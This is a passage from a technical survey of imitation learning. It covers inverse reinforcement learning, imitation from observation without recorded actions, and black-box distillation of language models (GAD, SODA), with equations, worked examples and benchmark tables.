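Since $Q - V = \log\pi$, the first term is exactly the log loss of behaviour cloning. The second term penalises large implied rewards, with strength set by $\alpha$. It also connects the values of successive states, whereas cloning treats each state separately. The online version adds the learner's own experience. With continuous actions, $V$ is hard to compute, so the method trains a separate policy network alongside $Q$.

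Trained on one demonstration of the humanoid, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, close to the expert's 5,313, while GAIL scored 233 and DAC 381. Part of this gap may reflect how well Garg and colleagues tuned the older methods. In their Ant results, DAC did worse than GAIL, although Kostrikov and colleagues had found that DAC did better with four demonstrations.

On Hopper, the rewards IQ-Learn recovered had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards. The recovered rewards still depend on the environment's transitions, so they do not transfer easily to a changed environment.

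### Avoiding a full search for each reward

Classical IRL avoids the unstable game of adversarial training, but it must solve a whole reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward. Each of these problems can require a very long search. If a task requires 20 correct left-or-right choices in a row, and only the full sequence earns a reward, a learner that tries sequences at random needs about a million attempts on average to earn it.

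*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy and colleagues, 2023) shortens the search by starting the learner from states that the expert visited. In the example, the learner can start just before the last choice, try both options, and then move the start back one choice at a time, which takes about 40 attempts. The paper proves that this approach can shorten the search exponentially, and it reports faster learning on continuous control tasks. The method requires a simulator that can restore recorded states. Errors can compound again if the learner practises only from the expert's states, so the practical version mixes in ordinary starts.

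*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy on a mixture of the expert's recordings and the learner's own experience. This gives the learner data from good states before it can reach them, without the need to restore states. The paper reports that the method took fewer environment steps than standard IRL on continuous control tasks.

Orsini and colleagues had less success with a similar mixture in adversarial training. Adding expert data helped very little, and on the humanoid, even one expert step for every 256 of the learner's significantly hurt performance. They suspect that the discriminator had memorised the demonstrations and rewarded them too highly. They also note that expert data help most when rewards are rare, whereas a discriminator gives a reward at every step.

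Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the full search with a small policy update and then adjust the reward to fit the result. Their method, TRIRL, repeats four steps:

1. Train a classifier to compare the expert with the current policy, and use it to propose a large change to the reward.
2. Find the best policy for the proposed reward within a *trust region*, a limited KL divergence from the current policy.
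3. Read off the multiplier $\eta$, which measures how strongly this limit held the policy back.
4. Keep only a fraction $1/(1+\eta)$ of the proposed change to the reward.

The new policy is then exactly optimal for the corrected reward. For example, suppose a driver model gives a motorway and another road equal rewards and takes each half the time. The classifier proposes a reward of 1.2 for the motorway, and the limit on the policy gives $\eta = 2$. The best policy within the limit takes the motorway 60% of the time. Without the limit, the best policy would do the same if the motorway's reward were 0.4, a third of 1.2. TRIRL therefore records 0.4 as the reward and continues from there.

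In theory, every round of TRIRL brings the learner closer to the expert, as in classical IRL. In practice, this guarantee is only approximate, because neural networks estimate both the reward and the difference between the learner's and the expert's frequencies. An accurate classifier helps TRIRL instead of stalling it, because the method needs a good estimate of that difference.

TRIRL scored 2.4 times as high as leading imitation methods across the benchmark, averaged over the middle half of runs. The tasks included five simulated bodies, with 30 demonstrations each, and walking and running robots. Giving GAIL TRIRL's limit on policy updates did not produce the same improvement, so the limit alone does not explain the result.

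TRIRL's rewards also remained useful after training. The table gives the scores of new policies trained from scratch on each method's reward, with the expert's score set to 1.

| Task | TRIRL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, same environment | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Ant, two legs disabled | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Maze, wall moved | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| HalfCheetah, against the wind | 0.63 | 0.16 |

AIRL's score in the maze is far below the score originally reported, and only some of its runs learned anything useful. Neither AIRL nor TRIRL removes the basic ambiguity of IRL. TRIRL also did not always outperform AIRL. On Hopper, it reached 0.49 during training in this test, compared with 0.68 for AIRL.

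*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method that guarantees each reward update makes the expert's behaviour more likely under the model. The method matched or beat leading alternatives on simulated robots and on a task with real animal behaviour.

### What each method spends

The table compares the resources that the main methods use. The figures come from different tasks, so they show which resources each method uses most but can't be used to rank the methods.

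| Method and example | Demonstrations | Environment steps | Expert queries | Reinforcement learning runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, HalfCheetah | 25 short recordings | 0 | 0 | None |
| DAgger, Super Tux Kart | 1 lap to start | About 15,000 | About 15,000 | None |
| Classical IRL, driving simulator | 1 two-minute recording per style | Runs of the learner, or a known transition rule | 0 | One full run per reward update |
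| GAIL, HalfCheetah | 4 short recordings | 25 million | 0 | One, alternating with the discriminator |
| DAC, simulated robots | 4 | About a tenth of GAIL's | 0 | One, reusing old data |
| Moment matching (TV-AIL), Hopper | 1 | Runs of the learner | 0 | One, alternating with the discriminator |
| IQ-Learn, Atari | 20 | About 300,000 | 0 | One, training $Q$ |
| IQ-Learn from recordings only, Acrobot | 1 | 0 | 0 | None in the environment |
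| IRL without reinforcement learning | Recordings with restorable states | Exponentially fewer than classical IRL in the worst case | 0 | Short searches from the expert's states |
| Hybrid IRL | Recordings to mix with the learner's data | Fewer than standard IRL | 0 | Updates on mixed data |
| TRIRL, simulated bodies | 30 | About 30 to 80 million | 0 | One, in small policy updates |

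## Recordings that show states but not actions

Every method in the table above needs the expert's actions, and many recordings do not contain them. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (Sun and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a person showing a robot how to lift a cup. A camera captures the arm's movement but not the forces and torques that produce it. Behaviour cloning then has no action to predict, and GAIL's discriminator lacks half of its input.

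Learning from such recordings is called *imitation from observation*. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) divides the methods for robots into two families. One infers the missing actions and then clones them. The other turns the observed states into a reward or a matching objective and trains the robot on that.

### Inferring the actions

An *inverse dynamics model* estimates which action took an agent from one state to the next. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, use one in a method called BCO:

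1. Let the robot act at random, and record each state, action and next state.
2. Train the model to predict the action from the two states.
3. Apply the model to each pair of successive states in the expert's recording, and label the pair with the most probable action.
4. Clone the labelled recording.

The random practice does not depend on the task, so the robot can do it once, somewhere safe, and reuse the resulting model for many later demonstrations. The practice took 1,000 steps for balancing a pole on a cart and 500,000 for the four-legged Ant. With ten demonstrations per task, GAIL needed at least 40 times as many steps to reach BCO's score, even though it also had the expert's actions. BCO did almost as well as GAIL on Ant but worse than the other methods at driving a car up to a target point.

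The weak point is step 3, because the best guess about an action depends on who is acting. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given a transition is

$$P_\pi(a \mid s,s') = \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'}P(s' \mid s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)},$$

which includes the policy $\pi$. In the five-cell corridor, the robot's wheels slip one time in ten. When a robot that acts at random remains in the middle cell, it chose to stay 83% of the time. When the expert remains there, it chose to stay only 9% of the time, because it nearly always tries to move and its wheels slipped. BCO would label all of these transitions "stay". The cloned policy would then stay with probability 0.109, compared with the expert's 0.01.

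BCO has an optional stage in which the robot runs the cloned policy, retrains the model on the new experience and clones again. This stage improved scores in the experiments, but it would not help in the corridor, where "stay" would still be the most probable label.

*Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) describes a related problem. The model trains on states the robot reaches but has to label states the expert reaches, where it may be inaccurate. Even with perfect labels, small errors can compound because the last step is still cloning.

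*Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) reduces the amount of practice by learning from the recordings before the robot practises. From the recordings alone, the method learns that the expert makes, say, four kinds of move, and when the expert makes each one. The robot then needs only a few trials to find out which of its own actions produces each kind of move. The method works best when a short list of moves can describe the behaviour, which is a poor assumption for a robot arm with continuous controls.

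### Matching transitions

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, avoid guessing the actions. Their method, GAIfO, aims for the learner's actions to have the same effects as the expert's, whatever those actions are. It compares how often the two agents make each move from one state to another. This frequency is the *state-transition occupancy*:

$$\rho_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a P(s' \mid s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a).$$

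It adds up the state-action occupancy over all the actions that could have caused the transition. With the arguments $(s,s')$ left out for brevity, GAIfO's objective is

$$\min_\pi\ \max_D\ \sum_{s,s'}\Big[\rho_{\pi_E}\log(1-D) + \rho_\pi\log D\Big].$$

This is GAIL's objective with the next state in place of the action and without the entropy term. As in GAIL, a high discriminator output means that the transition looks like the learner's. The learner's own actions are still available, so reinforcement learning can make an action more likely when it leads to a transition that resembles the expert's.

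In the corridor, this recovers the policy that BCO gets wrong, even though no single transition shows whether the wheels slipped. In the recordings, the expert moves left from the middle cell on 44.55% of its visits. Only the action "left" can cause that move, and it succeeds 90% of the time, so a learner can match the frequency only by choosing left with probability 0.495. The same holds for right, which leaves a probability of 0.01 for staying.

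Torabi, Warnell and Stone tested GAIfO on simulated tasks that included swinging up a pendulum, balancing a double pendulum, hopping and walking. They recorded demonstrations from experts trained on the true reward. They averaged each method's scores over ten trials, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. GAIfO did about as well as GAIL, and both matched the expert on the swing-up task. BCO did well on the double pendulum but poorly on the other three tasks, perhaps because its errors compounded.

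"Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation" also compares its method, GAIfO, with time-contrastive networks, which reward the learner for resembling the demonstration at the same moment. That method did badly at hopping and walking, where the same states recur, and at balancing, where the timing does not matter.

In another set of tests, the learner had only video of the expert and of itself. The discriminator received three consecutive frames at a time, because a single image does not show speed. GAIfO fell short of the expert, which had used exact measurements of the state. But it did as well as a policy trained on the true reward from the same kind of images, so the shortfall may come from learning from images rather than from the missing actions.

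Like GAIL, GAIfO has to run the learner many times. Torabi, Geiger and colleagues (2019) say in *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* that needing so many runs often prevents such methods from being used on physical robots.

### Different actions with the same effect

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, worked out exactly what GAIfO loses by ignoring actions. Using reverse KL in place of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, they proved that

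$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a),\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,s'),\rho_{\pi_E}(s,s')\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\pi(a \mid s,s'),P_{\pi_E}(a \mid s,s')\big).$$

The left side is GAIL's mismatch minus GAIfO's. The right side measures how differently the two agents bring about the same transition, averaged over the learner's transitions. In the proof, both agents face the same transition rule, so adding the next state to the comparison of state-action pairs does not change their KL divergence. That divergence then splits into a part for the transition and a part for the action given the transition.

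If only one action can produce each transition, the right side is zero and the actions add no information. Otherwise, a learner can match every transition and still act differently from the expert. Suppose an agent can either walk or jump to the next square, and the expert walks 90% of the time. A learner that always jumps makes the same transitions, but its disagreement with the expert is $\ln(1/0.1) = 2.30$.

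If the reward depends only on the agent's position, the jumping learner earns as much as the expert. If the reward also penalises energy use and jumping uses more energy, the learner earns less, and no amount of video would reveal the mistake. *MobILE* (Kidambi, Chang and Sun, 2021) assumes that the reward depends only on states or transitions, because without further assumptions a learner cannot optimise a reward that depends on hidden actions.

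Yang and colleagues' method, IDDM, extends GAIfO with a bonus for varied actions and states. In the example, a learner that walks and jumps equally often has a disagreement of 0.51, compared with 2.30 for one that always jumps. The bonus limits the damage from a wrong guess but provides no information about what the expert did.

They compared the methods on standard control tasks. Each score averages 50 trials of the learned policies.

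| Task | BCO | GAIfO | IDDM | GAIL, with actions | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 200 | 198 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Double pendulum | 80 | 4,241 | 9,360 | 9,175 | 9,319 |
| Hopper | 1,266 | 1,021 | 3,301 | 3,250 | 3,646 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,557 | 3,955 | 5,699 | 6,279 | 5,989 |
| Ant | 563 | −1,415 | 2,800 | 5,509 | 5,747 |

GAIfO did much worse here than in the original tests, and BCO beat it on every task except the double pendulum. On Hopper, GAIfO scored less than a third as much as GAIL. That score is close to the roughly 1,000 that Kostrikov and colleagues' learner reached with a fixed reward for every step, so GAIfO may have learned little more than to stay upright.

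IDDM's improvement does not prove that ambiguous actions caused GAIfO's low scores, since a bonus for variety also helps a learner explore. Yang and colleagues ran a simpler, more direct test in a grid world, where they increased the number of actions that could make the same move. GAIL and GAIfO did equally well when there was only one action per move, and GAIL's lead grew as they added more.

### Trying actions to see what they do

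Without the expert's actions, the learner must also learn more by experiment. Suppose a video shows a person opening a door by pressing one of 100 buttons, but the keypad is out of view. A recording of the action would identify the button, whereas a viewer of the video would have to try about 50 buttons on average.

Kidambi and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited recordings of the expert's states, there are problems with $A$ actions in which any method's total loss over $T$ attempts is at least of the order of $\sqrt{AT}$. The number of attempts needed for a given average loss therefore grows in proportion to $A$. When the recordings include actions, the number of recordings that cloning needs grows only with $\log A$. Going from 10 actions to 1,000 multiplies the number of attempts by 100 and the number of recordings by 3.

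Sun, Vemula and colleagues had already developed FAIL, a method with a guarantee for this setting. It trains a separate policy for each step of the episode, starting with the first, so that the distribution of next states matches the expert's at that step. The number of samples it needs does not depend on the number of states, which matters when the states are images. But it cannot reuse data from one step at another, which makes it inefficient for long tasks.

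Kidambi and colleagues' method, MobILE, learns a *forward* model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Unlike an inverse model, a forward model has a single right answer even when several actions have the same effect. The learner trains in this model to match the expert's states, and earns a bonus for actions whose predicted effects are uncertain. With ten demonstrations, MobILE achieved 1.11 times the expert's score on Hopper and 0.98 times on Walker2d. It beat BCO and GAIfO within a fixed number of environment steps, although GAIfO might have caught up with more steps. Without the bonus, MobILE learned more slowly or failed to match the expert.

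### When the learner has a different body

GAIfO assumes that the learner can make the expert's transitions. The survey *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a slow robot imitating a fast one. If the expert covers a metre between two frames and the learner can cover only half a metre, no policy will match the expert's transitions.

Matching only how often each state occurs removes this obstacle, because a slow robot can still pass through the same places. But it also discards the order of the states. Burnwal and colleagues point out that agents circling clockwise and anticlockwise visit the same states equally often. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the order matters in practice. GAIfO's score fell from 3,955 to 2,897 on HalfCheetah and from −1,415 to −5,062 on Ant when they gave its discriminator single states instead of transitions.

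Another solution is to keep matching transitions but ignore the ones the learner cannot make. Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, estimate which these are from the robot's own experience. Their method, EF-GAIfO, trains a network to compress and reconstruct the transitions that the robot has made. If the network reconstructs one of the expert's transitions badly, the robot has probably never done anything like it. The transition then gets a low weight $f$, between 0 and 1, in the discriminator's objective:

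$$\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[f\log D(s,s')] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1-D(s,s'))].$$

Here, a high discriminator output $D$ means "expert", and the learner's reward is $-\log(1-D)$. For a transition with a weight of 0, the best output is 0, so the learner gets no reward for attempting it.

The researchers first tested the method on a simulated point with a speed limit, using demonstrations that were partly too fast for it. They then made 30 recordings of a person reaching for an object and picking it up with a handheld device, and trained a four-legged robot with a gripper to do the same. WGAIfO, one of the methods they compared, also weights the demonstrations, but with a technique designed to detect poor demonstrations rather than impossible ones. The table shows how often each method succeeded.

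| Test | EF-GAIfO | WGAIfO | GAIfO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, some demonstrations too fast | 90% | 20% | 15% |
| Point, some paths impossible | 100% | 20% | 50% |
| Robot in simulation, random target | 86% | 26% | 35% |
| Real robot, 40 trials | 75% | 15% | 15% |

The human demonstrations deliberately included fast and steeply tilted movements that would be hard for the robot, so the advantage may be smaller with ordinary recordings. The robot also trained in simulation and started with a policy that could already walk.

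Relying on experience is a drawback early in training, when the robot has little of it. In the first point test, the average weight of the possible transitions was only 0.14 after 100 rounds, and it rose to 0.92 after 3,000. A possible movement would keep a low weight if the robot never tried anything close to it. The method also ignores the robot's surroundings, so it cannot account for an obstacle or a slope that makes a movement impossible.

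### Which methods lead, and what they assume

No method has a clear lead. Burnwal and colleagues classify the methods without ranking them, and the published comparisons use different tasks, demonstrations and amounts of practice. For example, IDDM and MobILE each beat GAIfO in their own tests, but neither paper compares the two methods. Both families remain in use. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) builds on BCO, while EF-GAIfO builds on the adversarial approach.

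The survey describes several newer variants. One uses a diffusion model as the discriminator, which gave a more stable reward and better policies than a standard network. Others, including LobsDICE and SMODICE, work without running the learner. They use stored recordings of the learner's past behaviour, including its actions, to estimate which of those actions would reproduce the expert's state or transition frequencies, and then clone them.

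The choice therefore depends mainly on which assumptions hold.

| Method | Practice by the learner | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| BCO | Random runs, before the demonstration if necessary | A transition usually reveals its action |
| Latent policies | A few runs | A short list of moves describes the behaviour |
| GAIfO | Many runs | The learner can make the expert's transitions |
| IDDM | Many runs | As for GAIfO, and actions have certain outcomes |
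| MobILE | Runs to train a forward model | The reward does not depend on the action |
| LobsDICE, SMODICE | None, but stored runs with actions | The stored runs cover the behaviour to imitate |
| EF-GAIfO | Many runs | The robot's experience shows what it can do |

Sun and Ma consider recordings that include only some of the actions. Their method trains a discriminator on states alone and gives the learner an extra reward when its choice of action helps predict the recorded one. They report results comparable to those of leading methods even when some actions are missing.

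Most of these methods also assume that the recording shows the expert's state in the same form as the learner's, but an ordinary video shows someone else's body from the outside. Some methods learn to translate the expert's view into the learner's, and others learn a description of the scene that is the same from both viewpoints. According to Burnwal and colleagues, many of these methods can handle only small changes in camera angle or need someone to trim the irrelevant parts of the video first, so learning from the many videos online remains an open problem.

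## Language-model experts that return only text

In late 2026, companies that sell access to their strongest language models usually return only the text of an answer. Some interfaces add log probabilities for the chosen token and a few alternatives, but providers can withdraw them, as one developer found with newer Gemini models. The learner and the teacher may also split text into different tokens, which prevents a direct comparison of their probabilities. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) describes both obstacles for web agents (models that operate websites). OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, so an engineer may lack permission to distil a model even when the method would work.

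### Training on the teacher's text

The simplest method is *sequence-level distillation*, which Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush introduced in 2016. An engineer sends prompts to the teacher, stores the answers and trains the learner to predict them token by token. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer $y$, the loss given in *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

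This is behaviour cloning with whole answers as the demonstrations. It needs no probabilities from the teacher, and on average it minimises forward KL.

A model with a few billion parameters almost certainly cannot represent GPT-5's policy, so behavior cloning's strongest guarantees, which assume that it can, do not apply. Cloning also gives no feedback on which of the learner's own behaviors to correct.

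Another difficulty, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* points out, is that the teacher's text mixes decisions, such as which button to click, with phrasing and tone. A small learner has to copy both, although only the decisions matter for the task.

### A discriminator for whole answers

Generative adversarial distillation (GAD) lets the learner train on its own answers without any probabilities from the teacher. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, adapted the idea behind GAIL to text. Their discriminator is a copy of the learner with an extra output that gives each answer a single score, where a high score means "teacher". The procedure is:

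1. Collect one teacher answer for each prompt.
2. Warm up both models for one pass through the data. The learner trains on the teacher's answers, while the discriminator trains to score them above the learner's.
3. Have the current learner write eight answers to each prompt, and score them with the discriminator.
4. Use the scores as rewards in a policy-gradient update, which makes the better answers more likely.
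5. Update the discriminator on the new answers, each paired with the teacher's answer to the same prompt.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for two more passes through the data.

For a teacher's answer $y_E$ and a learner's answer $y$, the discriminator's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(D(y_E) - D(y)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss is 0.31 if the teacher's answer scores 2 and the learner's scores 1, and 1.31 if the scores are reversed. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the discriminator's scores do not need to be comparable between easy and hard prompts.

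The policy update uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which also uses differences between scores. It subtracts the mean score of the eight answers from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the eight scores. For example, three answers with scores of 1, 2 and 3 would get rewards of −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

Only step 1 uses the teacher, but the learner must keep generating text, and the discriminator is as large as the learner. Training a 14-billion-parameter learner took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs.

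### GAD's results with GPT-5-Chat

Ye and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. They tested the learners on 500 other LMSYS prompts and three sets of instructions from other sources. GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each prompt, then rated the learner's answer against it. A score of 50 means GPT-4o rated the two answers equally good.

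| Learner | LMSYS: before | Cloned | GAD | Other tests: before | Cloned | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

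GAD beat cloning for every learner, by a wider margin on the unfamiliar instructions than on LMSYS. In almost all comparisons, human raters preferred GAD's answer more than half the time and the other model's less than 30% of the time.

The scores do not measure how closely a learner imitates its teacher. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7 on LMSYS, slightly less than the 14B learner that GAD trained to imitate it. The 14B learner trained by cloning shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD learner did, but scored lower.

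GAD's lead may be partly due to its longer answers, which model judges can favour. Its 14B learner averaged 439 tokens per LMSYS answer, compared with 319 for the cloned learner and 329 for the teacher. Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o's scores to choose which version of each model to report, after excluding versions with unacceptable answer lengths.

Both the discriminator and the learner needed the warm-up. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered the 7B learner's LMSYS score from 50.8 to 49.0, just below cloning. Skipping the learner's lowered it to 49.7, probably because the discriminator could then tell the learner from the expert too easily. A discriminator twice the learner's size did slightly worse than one of equal size. Replacing the paired loss with a GAIL-style classification loss lowered the 3B learner's score by one point.

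The discriminator also has to keep learning. In one test, Ye and colleagues trained it on answers from a warmed-up learner and then froze it. After about 300 steps, the learner was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were unlike the teacher's. The frozen discriminator had never been trained on such answers labelled as the learner's, but continued updates would have included them in the next batch. Normal GAD training remained stable for thousands of steps.

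### What the score estimates

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out the ideal discriminator score. Consider two possible answers to a prompt, A and B, and let $q$ be the distribution of the learner's answers in the discriminator's training data. The teacher writes A and the learner writes B in a fraction $\pi_E(A)\,q(B)$ of the pairs, and the reverse happens in a fraction $\pi_E(B)\,q(A)$. The paired loss is lowest when the difference in scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of these fractions:

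$$D^*(A) - D^*(B) = \log\frac{\pi_E(A)\,q(B)}{\pi_E(B)\,q(A)}.$$

For this to hold for every pair of answers, the score must be

$$D^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for all answers to the prompt. GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean.

If the discriminator trains only on answers from the current learner, then $q = \pi$. Averaging the score over the learner's own answers gives

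$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[D^*(x,y)\big] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_E) + c(x).$$

If the score is held fixed, an update that raises this average initially moves in exactly the direction that reduces reverse KL. On-policy distillation also aims to reduce reverse KL when the teacher's probabilities are available, and its token scores add up to $\log \pi_E(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$ over a whole answer. GAD's discriminator therefore estimates from text what the teacher's probabilities would provide directly.

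Suppose the teacher writes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, while the learner writes A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. Leaving out the constant, the ideal scores are $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ for A and −1.39 for B, a gap of 2.77. The learner's average score is $0.2 \times 1.39 - 0.8 \times 1.39 = -0.83$, which is the negative of its reverse KL, 0.83.

The estimate is much less informative than the real probabilities. It gives one number for an answer of several hundred tokens and does not identify which tokens lowered it. The formula also assumes unlimited data and a discriminator that can represent any score. In practice, the discriminator is trained on one teacher answer per prompt and must infer from other prompts what else the teacher might have written.

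A small experiment by Ye and colleagues is consistent with the connection to reverse KL. Their teacher's distribution had several peaks, but the learner could express only a single bell curve. Cloning spread the curve over all the peaks, while GAD concentrated it on the peaks the learner could reach.

### Keeping the learner's old answers

The learner changes after every update, so the answers the discriminator must judge keep changing too. The discriminator may also stop detecting a flaw that is missing from the latest answers, even if the learner could produce it again. Ma and colleagues therefore keep 4,096 recent comparisons and draw half of each discriminator batch from them. The learner still trains only on fresh answers.

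If the stored answers in the two-answer example are half A and half B, the mixture contains A with probability 0.35 and B with probability 0.65. The ideal gap falls from 2.77 to $\log\frac{0.8 \times 0.65}{0.2 \times 0.35} = 2.01$. The smaller gap would not change the learner's update if a group contained only these two scores, because GRPO divides by their spread. With more than two kinds of answer, the gaps shrink by different amounts and the update changes.

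Reusing old answers also introduces a bias. If the learner matched the teacher exactly while the stored answers were still evenly split, A would keep a lead of 0.77 and the update would push the learner past its target. Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which reuses old robot data, has the same theoretical flaw. The bias should be small here because the store covers only about the last 16 updates.

Ma and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat's answers as training data and had three models judge the results. The table gives averages over four sets of chat prompts.

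| Learner | Judge | Before | Cloned | GAD | GAD with old answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

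Using the old answers raised GAD's average by 1.0 to 2.0 points, and the improvement appeared for both learners, all three judges and all four sets. The 24 comparisons share prompts and reference answers, so they are not independent.

Standard GAD's lead over cloning was less certain. All three judges rated the same answers from the Qwen learner, but they put the lead at 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points, so a margin of one or two points from a single judge is weak evidence that one method is better.

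### When the scores bunch together

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, found a mismatch between GAD's discriminator and GRPO. The discriminator is trained to separate the teacher's answers from the learner's, but GRPO needs rewards that rank the learner's own answers by quality.

The paired loss can even discourage such distinctions. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2 and two learner answers score 1 and −1. The average loss is 0.18. If both learner answers scored 0, their mean would be the same, but the loss would fall to 0.13. Cui and colleagues prove that, for a fixed teacher score and a fixed mean, the loss is lowest when all the learner's answers have the same score.

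This is consistent with the ideal score, which separates good answers from bad ones because it averages over everything the teacher might write, including answers much like the learner's better attempts. With only one recorded teacher answer per prompt, the discriminator gets less training signal for telling those better attempts from worse ones.

Dividing by the spread makes the problem worse because scores of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 then produce the same rewards as scores of 1, 2 and 3. A tiny error in the discriminator can therefore decide which answer training reinforces. In a run with a 3B Qwen learner, about 8.5% of GAD's groups had a spread below 0.15 times the overall spread, and this share hardly changed during training. Sampling twice as many answers per prompt helped little in a similar test with a 1B Llama learner.

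Their remedy, groupwise reward geometry conditioning (GRGC), makes two changes:

- **While training the discriminator,** it adds a small penalty that pulls the sorted scores in each group towards the spacing of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.
- **While training the learner,** it standardises the scores and raises their size to the power 1.5, keeping the sign. A score of 2 becomes 2.83 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.35, so clear differences count for more.

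With the 3B Qwen learner, fewer than 2% of groups still had a very small spread, and each of those contained eight identical answers. The LMSYS score, judged by Qwen2.5-72B, was 50.2, compared with 48.4 for GAD and 47.1 for cloning. After the standard single pass of adversarial training, the first change alone lowered the score to 47.5, while the second alone raised it to 48.9. The penalty controls how far apart the discriminator's scores are but not their order, so the method still depends on the discriminator to identify the better answers.

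GAD was again less reliable than in its original tests. For a 1B Llama learner, it scored below cloning on two of the four prompt sets, while GRGC beat cloning on all four.

### Learning from the first bad answers

Chen and colleagues' method, SODA, has no discriminator and does not generate text during training. Before training begins, the learner answers each prompt once. SODA treats the teacher's answer $y^+$ as preferred and this first attempt $y^-$ as rejected. After a short warm-up on the teacher's text, it applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

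$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_w(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_w(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_w$ is the learner after the warm-up, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the new policy closer to it. The loss makes the teacher's answers more likely and the learner's first attempts less likely.

This is GAD's paired loss with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_w)$ in place of the discriminator's score, so the density-ratio result applies here too. If $\pi_0$ is the original learner, the ideal solution is

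$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_w(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and no warm-up, $\pi_w$ equals $\pi_0$ and the solution is exactly the teacher's distribution. But if the warm-up had brought the learner to an even split in the two-answer example, the solution would give A a probability of 0.94, compared with the teacher's 0.8. SODA can therefore exaggerate the differences between the teacher and the original learner.

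In tests on four learners and four sets of chat prompts, SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of the 16 combinations, by an average of 0.9 points. Training the 7B Qwen learner took about 4 hours with SODA instead of 40 with GAD, and used 27% less memory per GPU. The time saving is more convincing than the quality lead, because Chen and colleagues took GAD's scores from the original paper instead of running GAD themselves.

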